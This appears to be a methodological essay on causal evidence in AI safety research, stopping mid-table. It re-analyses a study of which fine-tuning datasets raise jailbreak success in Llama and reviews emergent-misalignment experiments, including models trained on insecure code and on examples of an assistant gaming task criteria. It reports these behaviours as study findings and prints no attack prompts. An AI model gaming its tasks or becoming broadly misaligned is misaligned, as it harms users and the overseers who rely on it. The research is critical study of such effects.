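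Experiments confirm that strict corrections for multiple testing can reject useful changes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that pass a test. Agents using a Bonferroni-style rule improved by 2.35 points on average. Agents that kept the best candidate improved by 7.04 points, but they also adopted some changes that didn't really help. The paper's own, less strict method gained 7.02 points, so a team can avoid much of the loss by choosing a better procedure.

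Gupta and colleagues largely accept the argument that catastrophic risks may require action on preliminary evidence. They think an exploratory result can justify monitoring or further study, as long as the researchers don't present it as confirmed. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how a team should confirm anything after an unrestricted search.

A common way to avoid false findings is to split the sample, using one part to search for patterns and the other to test them. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods in which a language model searches for patterns in another model's behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the patterns reported were false. The team then had each method use half its queries to search and the other half to test what it had found, with a correction for the number of candidate patterns. This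 reduced the share of false patterns to around the 10% target, but also discarded 36% of the true ones.

Splitting a study into one half that picks candidates and another that tests them doesn't save training runs. Suppose each half has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at p < 0.05, and five of 65 candidates go through to the second half. The effect then has about a 47% chance of passing both stages, compared with 72% if the team had pooled all its runs and corrected for 65 tests. But the second half needs a correction only for the five candidates, however many graders, thresholds and categories the team tried in the first. The team should therefore split its runs if it can't count its tests, and otherwise pool them and correct for every test.

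The second half must use new examples of whatever the team based its choices on. Madras and colleagues sent new queries to the same model, which is enough for a claim about that model. If the team picked a request category because the gap was widest there, it needs new requests in that category. If it picked a dataset because one model trained on it did badly, it needs to train another model on that dataset, because more answers from the first model would repeat any accident of that training run.

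## One study examined in full: dataset features and jailbreaks

Most of the problems described so far can occur together in one study. *Accidental Vulnerability* is worth checking in detail because its question matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model, and its appendices include enough numbers for outsiders to redo much of the analysis. It first appeared as *Accidental Misalignment* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025), and the final version appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

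### What the team asked and found

The team wanted to know which features of a dataset make a model easier to attack after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of Llama on six datasets: Alpaca, three covering electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two (LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful) that pair harmful requests with answers that comply. All copies had the same learning rate, batch size and stopping rule. The team then ran three attacks, each using an algorithm to search for a prompt that works, with five attempts per request.

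All six copies had a higher average attack success rate (ASR) than the original model. ASR rose by 1 to 3 points for the four harmless datasets, and by 24 and 43 points for the two harmful ones. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed between 66.5% and 68.1%, compared with 68.0% for the original, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the rise.

Pandey and colleagues then measured 13 features of each dataset and correlated them with ASR. Six correlations were statistically significant:

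| Feature | Rank correlation with ASR | Reported p |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | +0.714 | 0.00087 |
| Toxicity of prompts | +0.708 | 0.0010 |
| Toxicity of answers | +0.701 | 0.0012 |
| Variety of words in prompts | +0.613 | 0.0068 |
| Positive tone of prompts | −0.664 | 0.0027 |
| Variety of words in answers | −0.714 | 0.00087 |

Finally, the team used a causal mediation analysis to test whether these features affect ASR by changing the model's internal activity, and concluded that toxic prompts do. The paper fairly refers to "the exploratory nature of this study", but it also says that the mediation analysis can "identify causal links between dataset features and model safeguards".

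### Seven successes in 240 tests

The appendix sorts the requests used in the attacks into five categories, which add up to 80 requests. Each request therefore accounts for 1.25 percentage points, and the published percentages convert into whole numbers of successes. The last column shows the same conversion for a separate test with 400 plain requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Successes in 240 attack tests | Change | Successes in 400 plain requests |
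|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45 | | 68 |
| Engineering | 48 | +3 | 68 |
| Alpaca | 49 | +4 | 70 |
| Law | 52 | +7 | 70 |
| Cybersecurity | 52 | +7 | 71 |
| LAT-Harmful | 102 | +57 | 228 |
| CB-Harmful | 148 | +103 | 249 |

The paper names legal and cybersecurity data among those that increased vulnerability. For the legal data, the largest rise under any one attack was 5.0 points, from 11 successes to 15. By category, the legal model complied with three more copyright requests and two more manipulation requests than the original, and one fewer cybercrime request. Even if the outcome changed for no other requests, a split of five gains and one loss is unremarkable, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time.

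That calculation accounts only for random variation in how the model responds to particular requests. Training runs also vary by chance, and the average rise of 2.9 points for the legal data is smaller than the 4-point standard deviation in Fraser and colleagues' noisiest case.

Across all three attacks, five of the legal model's seven extra successes were on copyright requests, most of which ask for song lyrics or passages from novels. On the 14 requests about crime, tested three times each, the original model had one success in 42 attempts. The four models trained on harmless data each had none or one, while the LAT-Harmful model had 22 and the CB-Harmful model had 30.

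The study therefore provides strong evidence that the two harmful datasets weakened the model's refusals, and almost none that the legal, cybersecurity or engineering data did. The latter data could still have had a small effect, since a test with 80 requests and one reported result per dataset and attack could easily miss it.

### Six datasets counted as eighteen

With 18 observations, a rank correlation of 0.714 gives the reported p-value of 0.00087, and the other reported p-values also fit 18 observations. Six datasets and three attacks make 18 pairs, but each dataset has the same answer length under every attack, so treating the pairs as 18 independent observations instead of six is pseudoreplication.

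Six datasets can be ranked in only 720 ways, so even a perfect correlation would have a one-sided p-value of 1/720, or about 0.0014, and a two-sided one of about 0.0028. The reported p-value is lower than both. A correlation of 0.714 across six datasets has a two-sided p-value of 98/720, or about 0.14. The correlation would have to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

A feature with no effect, such as the number of letters in the uploader's name, would rank the six datasets at random. The two harmful datasets could occupy any of 15 equally likely pairs of places, and in two of those pairs they are together at the top or the bottom. Recalculating the correlation from the published success rates shows that every ranking with them in either position yields a p-value below 0.01 if the analysis counts 18 observations. An irrelevant feature therefore has at least a 13% chance of passing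 a test that it should pass only 1% of the time. With 13 irrelevant features that are unrelated to each other, about two would pass on average.

### What the harmful datasets have in common

Suppose a feature is highest in CB-Harmful, second highest in LAT-Harmful, and ranks the four harmless datasets in random order. Given the success rates, its correlation with ASR across the 18 pairs will lie between 0.66 and 0.76, with an average of 0.71, which is almost exactly what the team found for answer length. The reported correlation is therefore what we would expect from any feature that distinguishes the harmful datasets from the others and carries no further information.

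A correlation stronger than about 0.64, in either direction, is possible only if both harmful datasets are at the same end of the ranking. Five of the six significant features have correlations stronger than that. Compared with the harmless datasets, the harmful ones have longer answers, more toxic prompts and answers, prompts with a more negative tone, and less varied vocabulary in their answers.

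Two of these features, answer length and variety, also measure nearly the same thing. The paper measures variety by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat more words, so this ratio tends to fall as answers get longer. That may be why the correlations for answer length (+0.714) and variety (−0.714) are equal in size but opposite in sign.

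The gap in the data is clearest when length and content are set out together.

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | Alpaca, engineering, law, cybersecurity | none |
| Harmful content | none | LAT-Harmful, CB-Harmful |

Separating the effect of length from that of content requires comparing cells in the same row, but each row has an empty cell. Statistical adjustment can't fill these cells. A regression that controlled for harmful content would have to estimate the effect of length from differences among the datasets within each row. The four harmless datasets differ by only four successes in 240, which leaves little variation to explain. Of the two harmful datasets, the one with longer answers led to the higher ASR, but with only two datasets, any property that differs between them will correlate with ASR. The same problem applies to toxicity and to the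 variety of words in answers.

### What mediation analysis assumes

The team used causal mediation analysis to go beyond correlation. The method splits the effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y into an indirect effect, which passes through a mediator M, and a direct effect, which does not. Here T is a feature of the dataset, such as the toxicity of its prompts. M is "drift", the amount the model's internal representation of text changes from one checkpoint to the next, 50 training steps later. Y is the ASR at that checkpoint.

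Such a split has a causal meaning only under strong assumptions. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, prove that researchers can recover the average indirect effect from data if a condition called sequential ignorability holds. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) states it in two parts:

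{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t), given T and X

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and X stands for the measured confounders. M(t) is the drift a model would show if the feature had the value t, and Y(t′, m) is the ASR it would have if the feature were set to t′ and the drift to m. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024) states the condition more plainly: no unmeasured factor may influence more than one of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome.

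The first part holds automatically when researchers assign the treatment at random. Pandey and colleagues instead used the datasets as they were, so harmful content is an obvious confounder. It makes the text more toxic, plausibly changes the model's internal activity, and trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

Adding a measure of harmful content to X would not fix the analysis, because the method also needs overlap, which means every value of the treatment must be possible at every value of X. None of the six datasets combines harmful content with low toxicity.

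The second part is harder still to satisfy. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out that even a randomised experiment can't guarantee it, because randomising the treatment doesn't randomise the mediator. If a team gave toxic data to randomly chosen models, something else could still cause both the drift and the higher ASR. Imai and colleagues therefore consider it essential to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to overturn the result. Pandey and colleagues report no such calculation.

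The mediator and the outcome also raise problems. The analysis measures ASR under a different attack, which changes the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of the prompt's words. This attack already succeeded 62.5% of the time on the original model. Averaged over ten checkpoints, it succeeded 69% to 70% of the time on the two models trained on harmful data and 61% to 66% of the time on the others. The analysis therefore concerns an effect of about 7 points and does little to explain the rises of 24 and 43 points under the main attacks.

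Drift measures the latest change in a model, while ASR presumably depends on all the changes so far. In the LAT-Harmful run, drift was about 60 times smaller at step 500 than at step 150, but ASR was slightly higher. At step 500, the Alpaca model was drifting more than 20 times as fast as either harmful model, but its ASR was lower.

### Reading the mediation table

| Feature | p in the correlation test | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect | p for the total |
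|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.0010 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.047 |
| Length of prompts | 0.32 | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.043 |
| Positive tone of prompts | 0.0027 | −0.59 | −0.01 | −0.60 | 0.047 |
| Variety of words in prompts | 0.0068 | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 0.047 |
| Toxicity of answers | 0.0012 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.039 |
| Variety of words in answers | 0.00087 | −0.89 | 0.12 | −0.77 | 0.045 |

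The paper says that the statistically significant features from the correlation test went into the mediation analysis, but only five of the six did. The table lists prompt length, which was not significant (p = 0.32), in place of the sixth, answer length. This is probably not a labeling error, because the effect in the table is negative, like the correlation for prompt length, while the correlation for answer length was positive. The paper's conclusion names prompt length as a key feature, but answer length, which tied for the strongest correlation, was not tested for mediation.

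The estimated direct effect of answer toxicity is 0.84, which the paper interprets as "clarifying the link between harmful labels and attack success". But the p-value is 0.59, so the data are compatible with no direct effect or a negative one.

The p-values in this row don't seem consistent with each other either. With ordinary tests, the direct effect of 0.84, with a p-value of 0.59, has a standard error of about 1.55, and the indirect effect of 0.10, with a p-value below 0.0002, has a standard error of less than 0.03. The total effect is the sum of the two, so its standard error should be close to that of the direct effect. But its p-value of 0.039 implies a standard error of about 0.46. Either the p-values come from different kinds of test or one of them is wrong.

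All six total effects have p-values between 0.039 and 0.047, although the effects range from 0.60 to 0.94. None would pass a Bonferroni correction for six tests, which requires p < 0.0083. The indirect effects of toxicity in prompts (p = 0.0053) and in answers would pass, but these p-values are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold and the independent cases were counted correctly.

### The result that holds

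Fine-tuning on harmful answers made the model much easier to attack. ASR rose under all three attacks, on the 400 plain requests, and on a second collection of requests, where it went from 15% to 62% and 72%. The team also repeated the fine-tuning on a Qwen and a Falcon model and tested them with one of the attacks. ASR rose by 18 and 31 points on each model, while the harmless datasets never raised it by more than about one point. Random variation in training is very unlikely to explain six rises of this size in six attempts. Earlier studies had found the same effect, but it is useful to see it consistently across three model families.

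The finding about answer length remains open. Pandey and colleagues did try a direct test, which they mention in the 2025 version and replaced with the mediation analysis in the published one. They removed the fifth of the examples with extreme values of a feature from each of two datasets and fine-tuned again. ASR fell by 5.56% with the cybersecurity data, and by 8.51% with CB-Harmful when they selected the examples by answer length. One of the attacks had succeeded 18 times on the cybersecurity model and 47 times on the CB-Harmful model, so these figures match one and four fewer successes. Changes this small could come from chance, or from having a fifth less data.

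*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* links the damage to long answers, but Guan and colleagues link it to short ones in *Benign Samples Matter!*. More than 90% of the harmless examples that their method selected as dangerous had exceptionally short answers, and fine-tuning Llama 2 on short answers made it refuse harmful requests less often. The resulting model could write only short replies, which limited the practical harm. Both teams used existing answers, so length could again have varied with content.

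### An experiment on answer length

A better test would vary length and content separately, so that all four cells in the earlier table have data. The team could take 1,000 harmless questions and have one model write two answers to each in plain prose, one of about 50 tokens and one of about 200. If the model being fine-tuned writes the answers, as in Fraser and colleagues' control, the two sets will be similarly familiar to it. The team would then shorten and lengthen the answers in an existing harmful dataset in the same way.

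Longer answers usually contain more information. To separate the effects of length and information, the study could add a second long version of each answer that states only the facts in the short version. If both long versions raise ASR, the extra words are probably responsible. If only the more informative version does, the apparent effect of length came from the added information.

The amount of training should also be controlled, because 1,000 long answers contain four times as much text as 1,000 short ones. Another group of runs could use 4,000 short answers, with four times as many per training step, to match the long-answer runs in both the number of steps and the amount of text.

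The team should also fix the number of steps instead of stopping at a set prediction error as Pandey and colleagues did. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues show that the first and last tokens of short answers have unusually high prediction errors, the last because the model has learned to predict longer answers. These two tokens account for much of a short answer's average error, so runs on short answers would tend to need more steps to reach the same error, and length would again vary with training time.

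If the spread between runs is as wide as in Fraser's noisiest case, detecting a five-point difference would take about ten runs per cell. The four cells would take 40 runs, and the two extra controls would add 20 if the team used them only for harmless content. Testing each model on all 400 HarmBench requests instead of 80 would reduce the noise from the choice of requests. The team should also add other types of attack, since all three attacks in the original study use algorithms to search for prompts.

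The last difficulty is that an answer's length may affect its grade. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, longer responses tended to receive higher harmfulness scores even among refusals, so the team would need blind human labels for responses from every cell.

If long answers raise ASR with both harmless and harmful content, length itself is dangerous, and a company would have some reason to shorten the answers in its training data. If they raise it only with harmful content, the more likely cause is that the model learns more about complying from long harmful answers. If they raise it with neither kind of content, and there are enough runs to rule out a difference that matters in practice, then the correlation of 0.714 came from the harmful content of two datasets.

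## Emergent misalignment and the use of matched controls

A team needs a matched control to separate the effect of length from that of content. A matched control is a comparison dataset or training run that differs from the treated one only in the property under study. Research on emergent misalignment illustrates what such controls can establish and what goes wrong when the match is imperfect.

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples gives harmful answers to harmless questions, such as how to make money quickly. Unlike a jailbroken model, it may still refuse harmful requests. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) tested its misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong effect. The rates in this section are therefore shares of misaligned answers, not attack success rates. Most of these studies count an answer as misaligned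 if a grader scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time. Fine-tuning it on bad financial advice raises the rate to 22%, while fine-tuning it instead on good advice in reply to the same questions raises the rate to 7%. Of the 20-point increase, 5 points then come from fine-tuning on answers to financial questions, whether good or bad, and the other 15 come from the advice being bad. But if the good answers are also twice as long as the bad ones, some of those 15 points could come from the difference in length.

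### Insecure code and its two controls

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

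Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, so this result alone does not show that the security flaws were responsible. The original study therefore trained models on two control datasets.

| Comparison model | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | The model already behaved this way |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
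| Fine-tuned on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Insecure code has this effect whatever the user asked for |

Neither control dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The natural conclusion is that the cause is flawed code given to someone who had not asked for it, rather than coding or flawed code alone.

Neither control is conclusive. The secure-code comparison isolates the effect of the security flaws only if users make the same requests in both datasets. If the requests differ, they could explain part of the result, although ordinary programming requests seem unlikely to make a model praise Nazis. Domingues and colleagues avoided this problem for 12 of their 13 datasets by using the same prompts in the control.

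The teaching control has a more serious problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching dataset and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. Asking for the code openly seems to keep the misalignment out of ordinary conversations without preventing it altogether. The control itself was fine, but the original study's test questions lacked such cues and so could not detect this effect.

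A control dataset can also cause misalignment itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took chemistry questions from an online forum and paired each with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. Fine-tuning on either set made models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Training only on the downvoted answers would have made their low quality seem responsible for the whole effect.

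Even when the questions match perfectly, a difference in misalignment could be due to how much each model learned. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally rose as prediction error on the training data fell. If one set of answers is easier to learn, the model trained on it may change more in the same number of steps, and the effect of this extra learning could be mistaken for an effect of the answers' harmfulness.

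### A cure that depended on answer length

Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. To study this, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. They also tried the opposite order. The risky answers came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4o wrote the safe ones. During training, they regularly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each.

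Training on the risky answers made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. Training on about 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when the team trained it on the risky answers again. If this were true, a developer could protect a model against bad data with only a few dozen examples.

Then the team noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They made a new version in which each safe answer had about as many tokens as its risky counterpart. With this version, the risky answers could misalign the realigned model again.

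The paper is not entirely clear about what disappeared. Its abstract says that the rapid realignment largely vanished, while the main text mostly reports that realignment stopped being permanent. These are different results, since realignment could well be rapid but temporary. The paper also does not establish why answer length matters. The longer answers may have given the model more training, or the model may have learned to write long answers and continued to do so through the next round of training.

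Either way, the result undermines the claims that a few safe examples protect a model against later bad data and that emergent misalignment must be superficial because it is so easy to remove. The second claim relied on how quickly the fix worked, but the fix's strength came partly from the length of the answers. The team also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes marks the start of misalignment. They saw a turn at about step 200, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour.

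The basic effect still stands. Risky financial advice made the model misaligned, and the misalignment returned when the safe answers had the same length as the risky ones. The study used one base model and mainly one dataset, though it found similar trends on bad medical advice, and it reports no repeated seeds. It shows that a difference in length can make misalignment falsely appear cured, but not how often this has happened in other studies.

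Realignment also seems to be real, at least on standard tests. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned versions of three models on good answers and found that most of the datasets they tried brought misalignment close to zero, even when the topic and type of request differed from those of the bad data. They used 4,100 good examples each time, about a hundred times the 40 that seemed sufficient in the unmatched experiment, so their result supports the claim that realignment is possible but not that it takes only a few examples. Standard tests can also miss misalignment that remains. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and found that the models could look aligned on the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code data.

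### The same content in another format

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether format, another surface feature like length, contributes to the misalignment a dataset produces. Datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice tend to produce more misalignment than insecure code, and they also look more like the test questions, since both consist of someone asking for advice. The team changed the format of datasets while trying to keep their content. For example, a wrong answer about blood donation became a computer function that returned the same wrong answer, and a piece of insecure code became a recommendation to use that code.

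Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The paper concludes that format alone can change the strength of the effect, and that the advice format is more harmful.

The second part of that conclusion has a problem. The paper reports drops in misalignment "across all tested models and datasets", which include the insecure code that the team turned into advice. If the advice format were more harmful, that change should have raised misalignment. Misalignment fell whether advice was turned into code or code into advice, which suggests that the rewriting itself weakened the data. For example, the original insecure code came without comment, whereas one rewritten answer openly defends its flaw and dismisses the safer option as fussiness. A useful control would be to have the same model rewrite the bad advice as differently worded advice. If misalignment fell there too, the cause would be the rewriting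 and not the format.

A cleaner way to hold content fixed is to keep the same words and change only their role. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this without fine-tuning, because a model can also pick up misaligned behaviour from examples in its prompt. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers and then an unrelated question, presenting the same text either as demonstrations of how an assistant replies or as excerpts from documents.

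| Topic of the eight answers | Misaligned, as demonstrations | Misaligned, as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 32.4% | 0.7% |
| Extreme sports | 33.8% | 1.0% |

These figures leave out answers that the grader could not score or found incoherent. The documents led to more such answers in some of the team's experiments, so excluding them could distort the comparison. When the team kept every answer in the total, the finance rates were 30.6% and 0.6%, so the exclusion makes little difference here.

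Eight particular answers might happen to be unusually persuasive, so the team also drew ten separate sets of eight for each topic and tested both versions of each set with 64 questions. That gives 640 answers per version, which the team correctly treated as ten independent cases, one per example set. In finance, the demonstrations produced more misalignment in all ten sets, by between 11 and 41 points (p = 0.002).

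Ten example sets support a claim about harmful examples in general, but only for this model. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of about 11 points in finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Since nobody changed the models' weights, the result does not show that fine-tuning data works in the same way.

### Crossing several factors

The demonstrations and documents contain the same harmful answers, but only the demonstrations include the users' questions, follow a question-and-answer layout, and end where the assistant's next reply would go. Liu and colleagues changed these features one at a time, using a single set of financial answers. They found that the results depended on whether the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue, and that the layout had almost no effect.

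They then used a factorial design, which tests every combination of two or more factors. Here the factors were the content of the documents (harmful or safe) and whether the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner. The team's earlier safe documents had been only about half as long as the harmful ones, so it rewrote them to within two words of their harmful counterparts. The rates for finance were:

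| | No request to continue | Request to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Safe documents | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful documents | 0.0% | 54.3% |

A team that tested only harmful documents would have found that the request raises misalignment by 54.3 points, and might have called the request dangerous. A team that always included the request would have found the same difference between harmful and safe documents, and might have blamed the content. A team that never included it would have declared harmful documents safe. All four cells together show that neither factor does anything without the other. The size of this interaction is the effect of the request with harmful documents minus its effect with safe ones:

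(54.3 − 0.0) − (0.0 − 0.0) = 54.3 points.

The paper acknowledges that ordinary obedience would produce the same pattern, since an obedient model continues whichever behaviour it is asked to continue, harmful or safe. The factorial design shows which combination of conditions produces the misalignment, but not what happens inside the model.

Askin and colleagues applied the same logic to fine-tuning data on a larger scale. They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). For each of the 12 combinations, they had a model write thousands of prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer, giving 24 datasets. They fine-tuned models on each misaligned dataset and tested every model on all 12 combinations.

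Most earlier studies varied only the topic of advice. They could show that a model trained on bad medical advice also gives bad financial advice, but not whether the misalignment had spread to everything or only to similar requests. The grid shows that misalignment spreads easily between domains and less easily between tasks. It was usually strongest when the test task matched the training task, and it also spread strongly between advice and tutoring.

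The task also determined how much misalignment the training produced overall. The next table gives the average share of misaligned answers across all 12 test combinations.

| Task in the bad training data | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69.4% | 62.7% |
| Advice | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Critique | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Summarising | 22.7% | 24.2% |

Differences between the three domains were much smaller. Each row averages over all of them, so the difference between tutoring and summarising cannot come from one task having a more dangerous topic. In a factorial design, every run also contributes to both the comparison of tasks and the comparison of domains, which helps here because the team used a single seed. One unusual run would account for only a third of a task's average, and the pattern also appeared in three different models.

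However, crossing the factors does not remove a confounder that comes with one of the tasks. The team normally kept a misaligned training answer only if the grader scored it below 30 for alignment. For summaries it raised the limit to 40, because the stricter limit missed summaries that were subtly misaligned by leaving out important warnings. The summaries may therefore have been a milder form of bad data, which could explain part of their low rates. The tests still used a limit of 30 for every task, so they probably also undercounted misaligned summaries, making misalignment appear to spread less to summarising than it did.

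To avoid problems of this kind, the team repeated the experiment with artificial data. It trained a small model from scratch on sequences of meaningless symbols, in which each task had two valid answers, and labelled one of them "misaligned". After fine-tuning on the "misaligned" answers to one task in one domain, the model gave such answers 84 to 93 points more often on that task in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other five tasks, the increase ranged from almost zero to 78 points. This supports the finding about tasks and domains without relying on a grader's opinion, but because the symbols are meaningless, the experiment can't test whether harmful content spreads differently.

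### When clean data strengthens the effect

All these comparisons assume that researchers can measure a dataset's effect by training a model on it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that this effect can depend on what else is in the training data.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. With these lists added, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

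The larger dataset also meant more training, which could have explained the result. To test this, the team trained another model on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture had taken, and it still never answered in German. Even training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, and nothing else, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

The paper proposes that the cause is confounding, this time inside the training data. When every example contains both a number task and the name Michael, the data don't show which of them goes with the German-speaking source. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, the larger feature, so the trait does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists work like a control group. They contain the task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the only feature that consistently goes with the trait.

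Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when a prompt mentions the name is

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of examples that carry the trait, n is the number of clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the other one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model. They act like a extra examples of the task alone and c extra examples of the name alone, all without the trait. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000, the formula gives

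no clean data: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

100,000 similar clean examples: L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%.

With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. The team chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the formula's result does not test the idea by being close to the measured 72%. The formula also does not explain why one of the two language models learned the trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 of the teacher's lists.

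The same thing happened with misalignment, but the effect was smaller. The training examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task under a system prompt that openly asked for this. Developers use such prompts in training so that a model links the bad behaviour to the request and behaves well without it. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples showed gaming and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Every dataset had 970 examples, so the amount of training was the same. These rates come from each run's worst checkpoint, so they are all somewhat too high, but this applies to the fully gamed dataset as well as the mixed one.

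The rate also depended on the kind of clean data used. It was 9.7% when Alpaca replaced the closely matched examples and 6.0% when school mathematics did. The same gaming examples could therefore be described as nearly harmless or clearly harmful depending on the data that accompanied them, so no single rate measures their effect.

Adding clean data can also appear to prevent misalignment while leaving most of it detectable by another test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, with at least three seeds per mixture. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like template, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the data.

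Clarke and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from two small language models and data they built for the purpose, and nobody has shown the effect in a large model's full training. Still, a few clear cases are enough to refute the assumption that researchers can always measure a dataset's effect on its own and add it to the effects of the other data.

### Artefact or condition

Answer length, format, framing and the surrounding data can all change the results of emergent misalignment studies, sometimes completely. Rao and colleagues lean towards treating emergent misalignment as largely an artefact. They write that the observed behaviour may partly reflect dataset quirks and evaluation choices, but that this does not mean the phenomenon is absent. Li and colleagues read the same kind of sensitivity as a sign of ordinary generalisation, which depends on the training data and follows rules that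 researchers can find.

A finding's sensitivity to a surface feature doesn't show whether the supposed cause has an effect that depends on that feature or has no effect at all. A medicine that works only when taken with food still works, and the description of its effect should mention the food. But if patients in a trial recovered because of the meal and would have done so without the medicine, the reported effect of the medicine was an artefact. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by keeping the surface feature the same in both conditions and checking whether the supposed cause still makes a difference.

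By this standard, the lasting cure of misalignment by a few safe examples was an artefact, because it disappeared when the safe and risky answers had the same length. The effect of harmful content has so far held up under controls. Risky advice still misaligned a model after length matching. Prompt-matched controls in the study by Domingues and colleagues produced almost no misalignment, and only harmful documents had any effect in the framing experiment. Changing the format reduced the misalignment by only about half.

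If misalignment spreads by ordinary generalisation, as in the second reading, it should be strongest on questions that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal representations to measure how close each of 822 prompts was to the training data, then measured how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before fine-tuning the correlation was −0.07, so the later correlation doesn't just reflect which prompts tend to get harmful answers anyway.

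The figure of −0.73 probably overstates the correlation, because the team grouped prompts into small bins and chose the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. Open-endedness is also a possible confounder. In the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The team found no strong link between closeness and open-endedness for insecure code, but the pattern appeared there too.

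This supports the view that the effect depends on surface features, but it also weakens some popular claims about what the effect is. If narrow training gave every model the same evil character, the details of the data should matter much less than they do. Li and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice, then removed the internal direction associated with its misalignment, which cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction they had found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. The two datasets therefore seem to have changed the model in different ways, although both produced "emergent misalignment".

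## What evidence a causal claim should require

Wang and colleagues compared 59 released models, Pandey and colleagues compared six datasets, and Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in a dataset and retrained the model. All three studies could appear under the headline "X makes models less safe", but only Fraser's team deliberately changed X and kept the rest of the data the same. Readers need wording that distinguishes these kinds of evidence.

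Reviewers of medical research often use a system called GRADE to rate certainty about an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) explains that evidence from randomised trials starts with a higher rating than evidence from other studies. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased methods or conflicting results, and they can raise it for a large effect.

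### Five levels of evidence

A similar standard for studies of training could have five levels. In the table, X stands for a property of the training data, such as long answers.

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Rival explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
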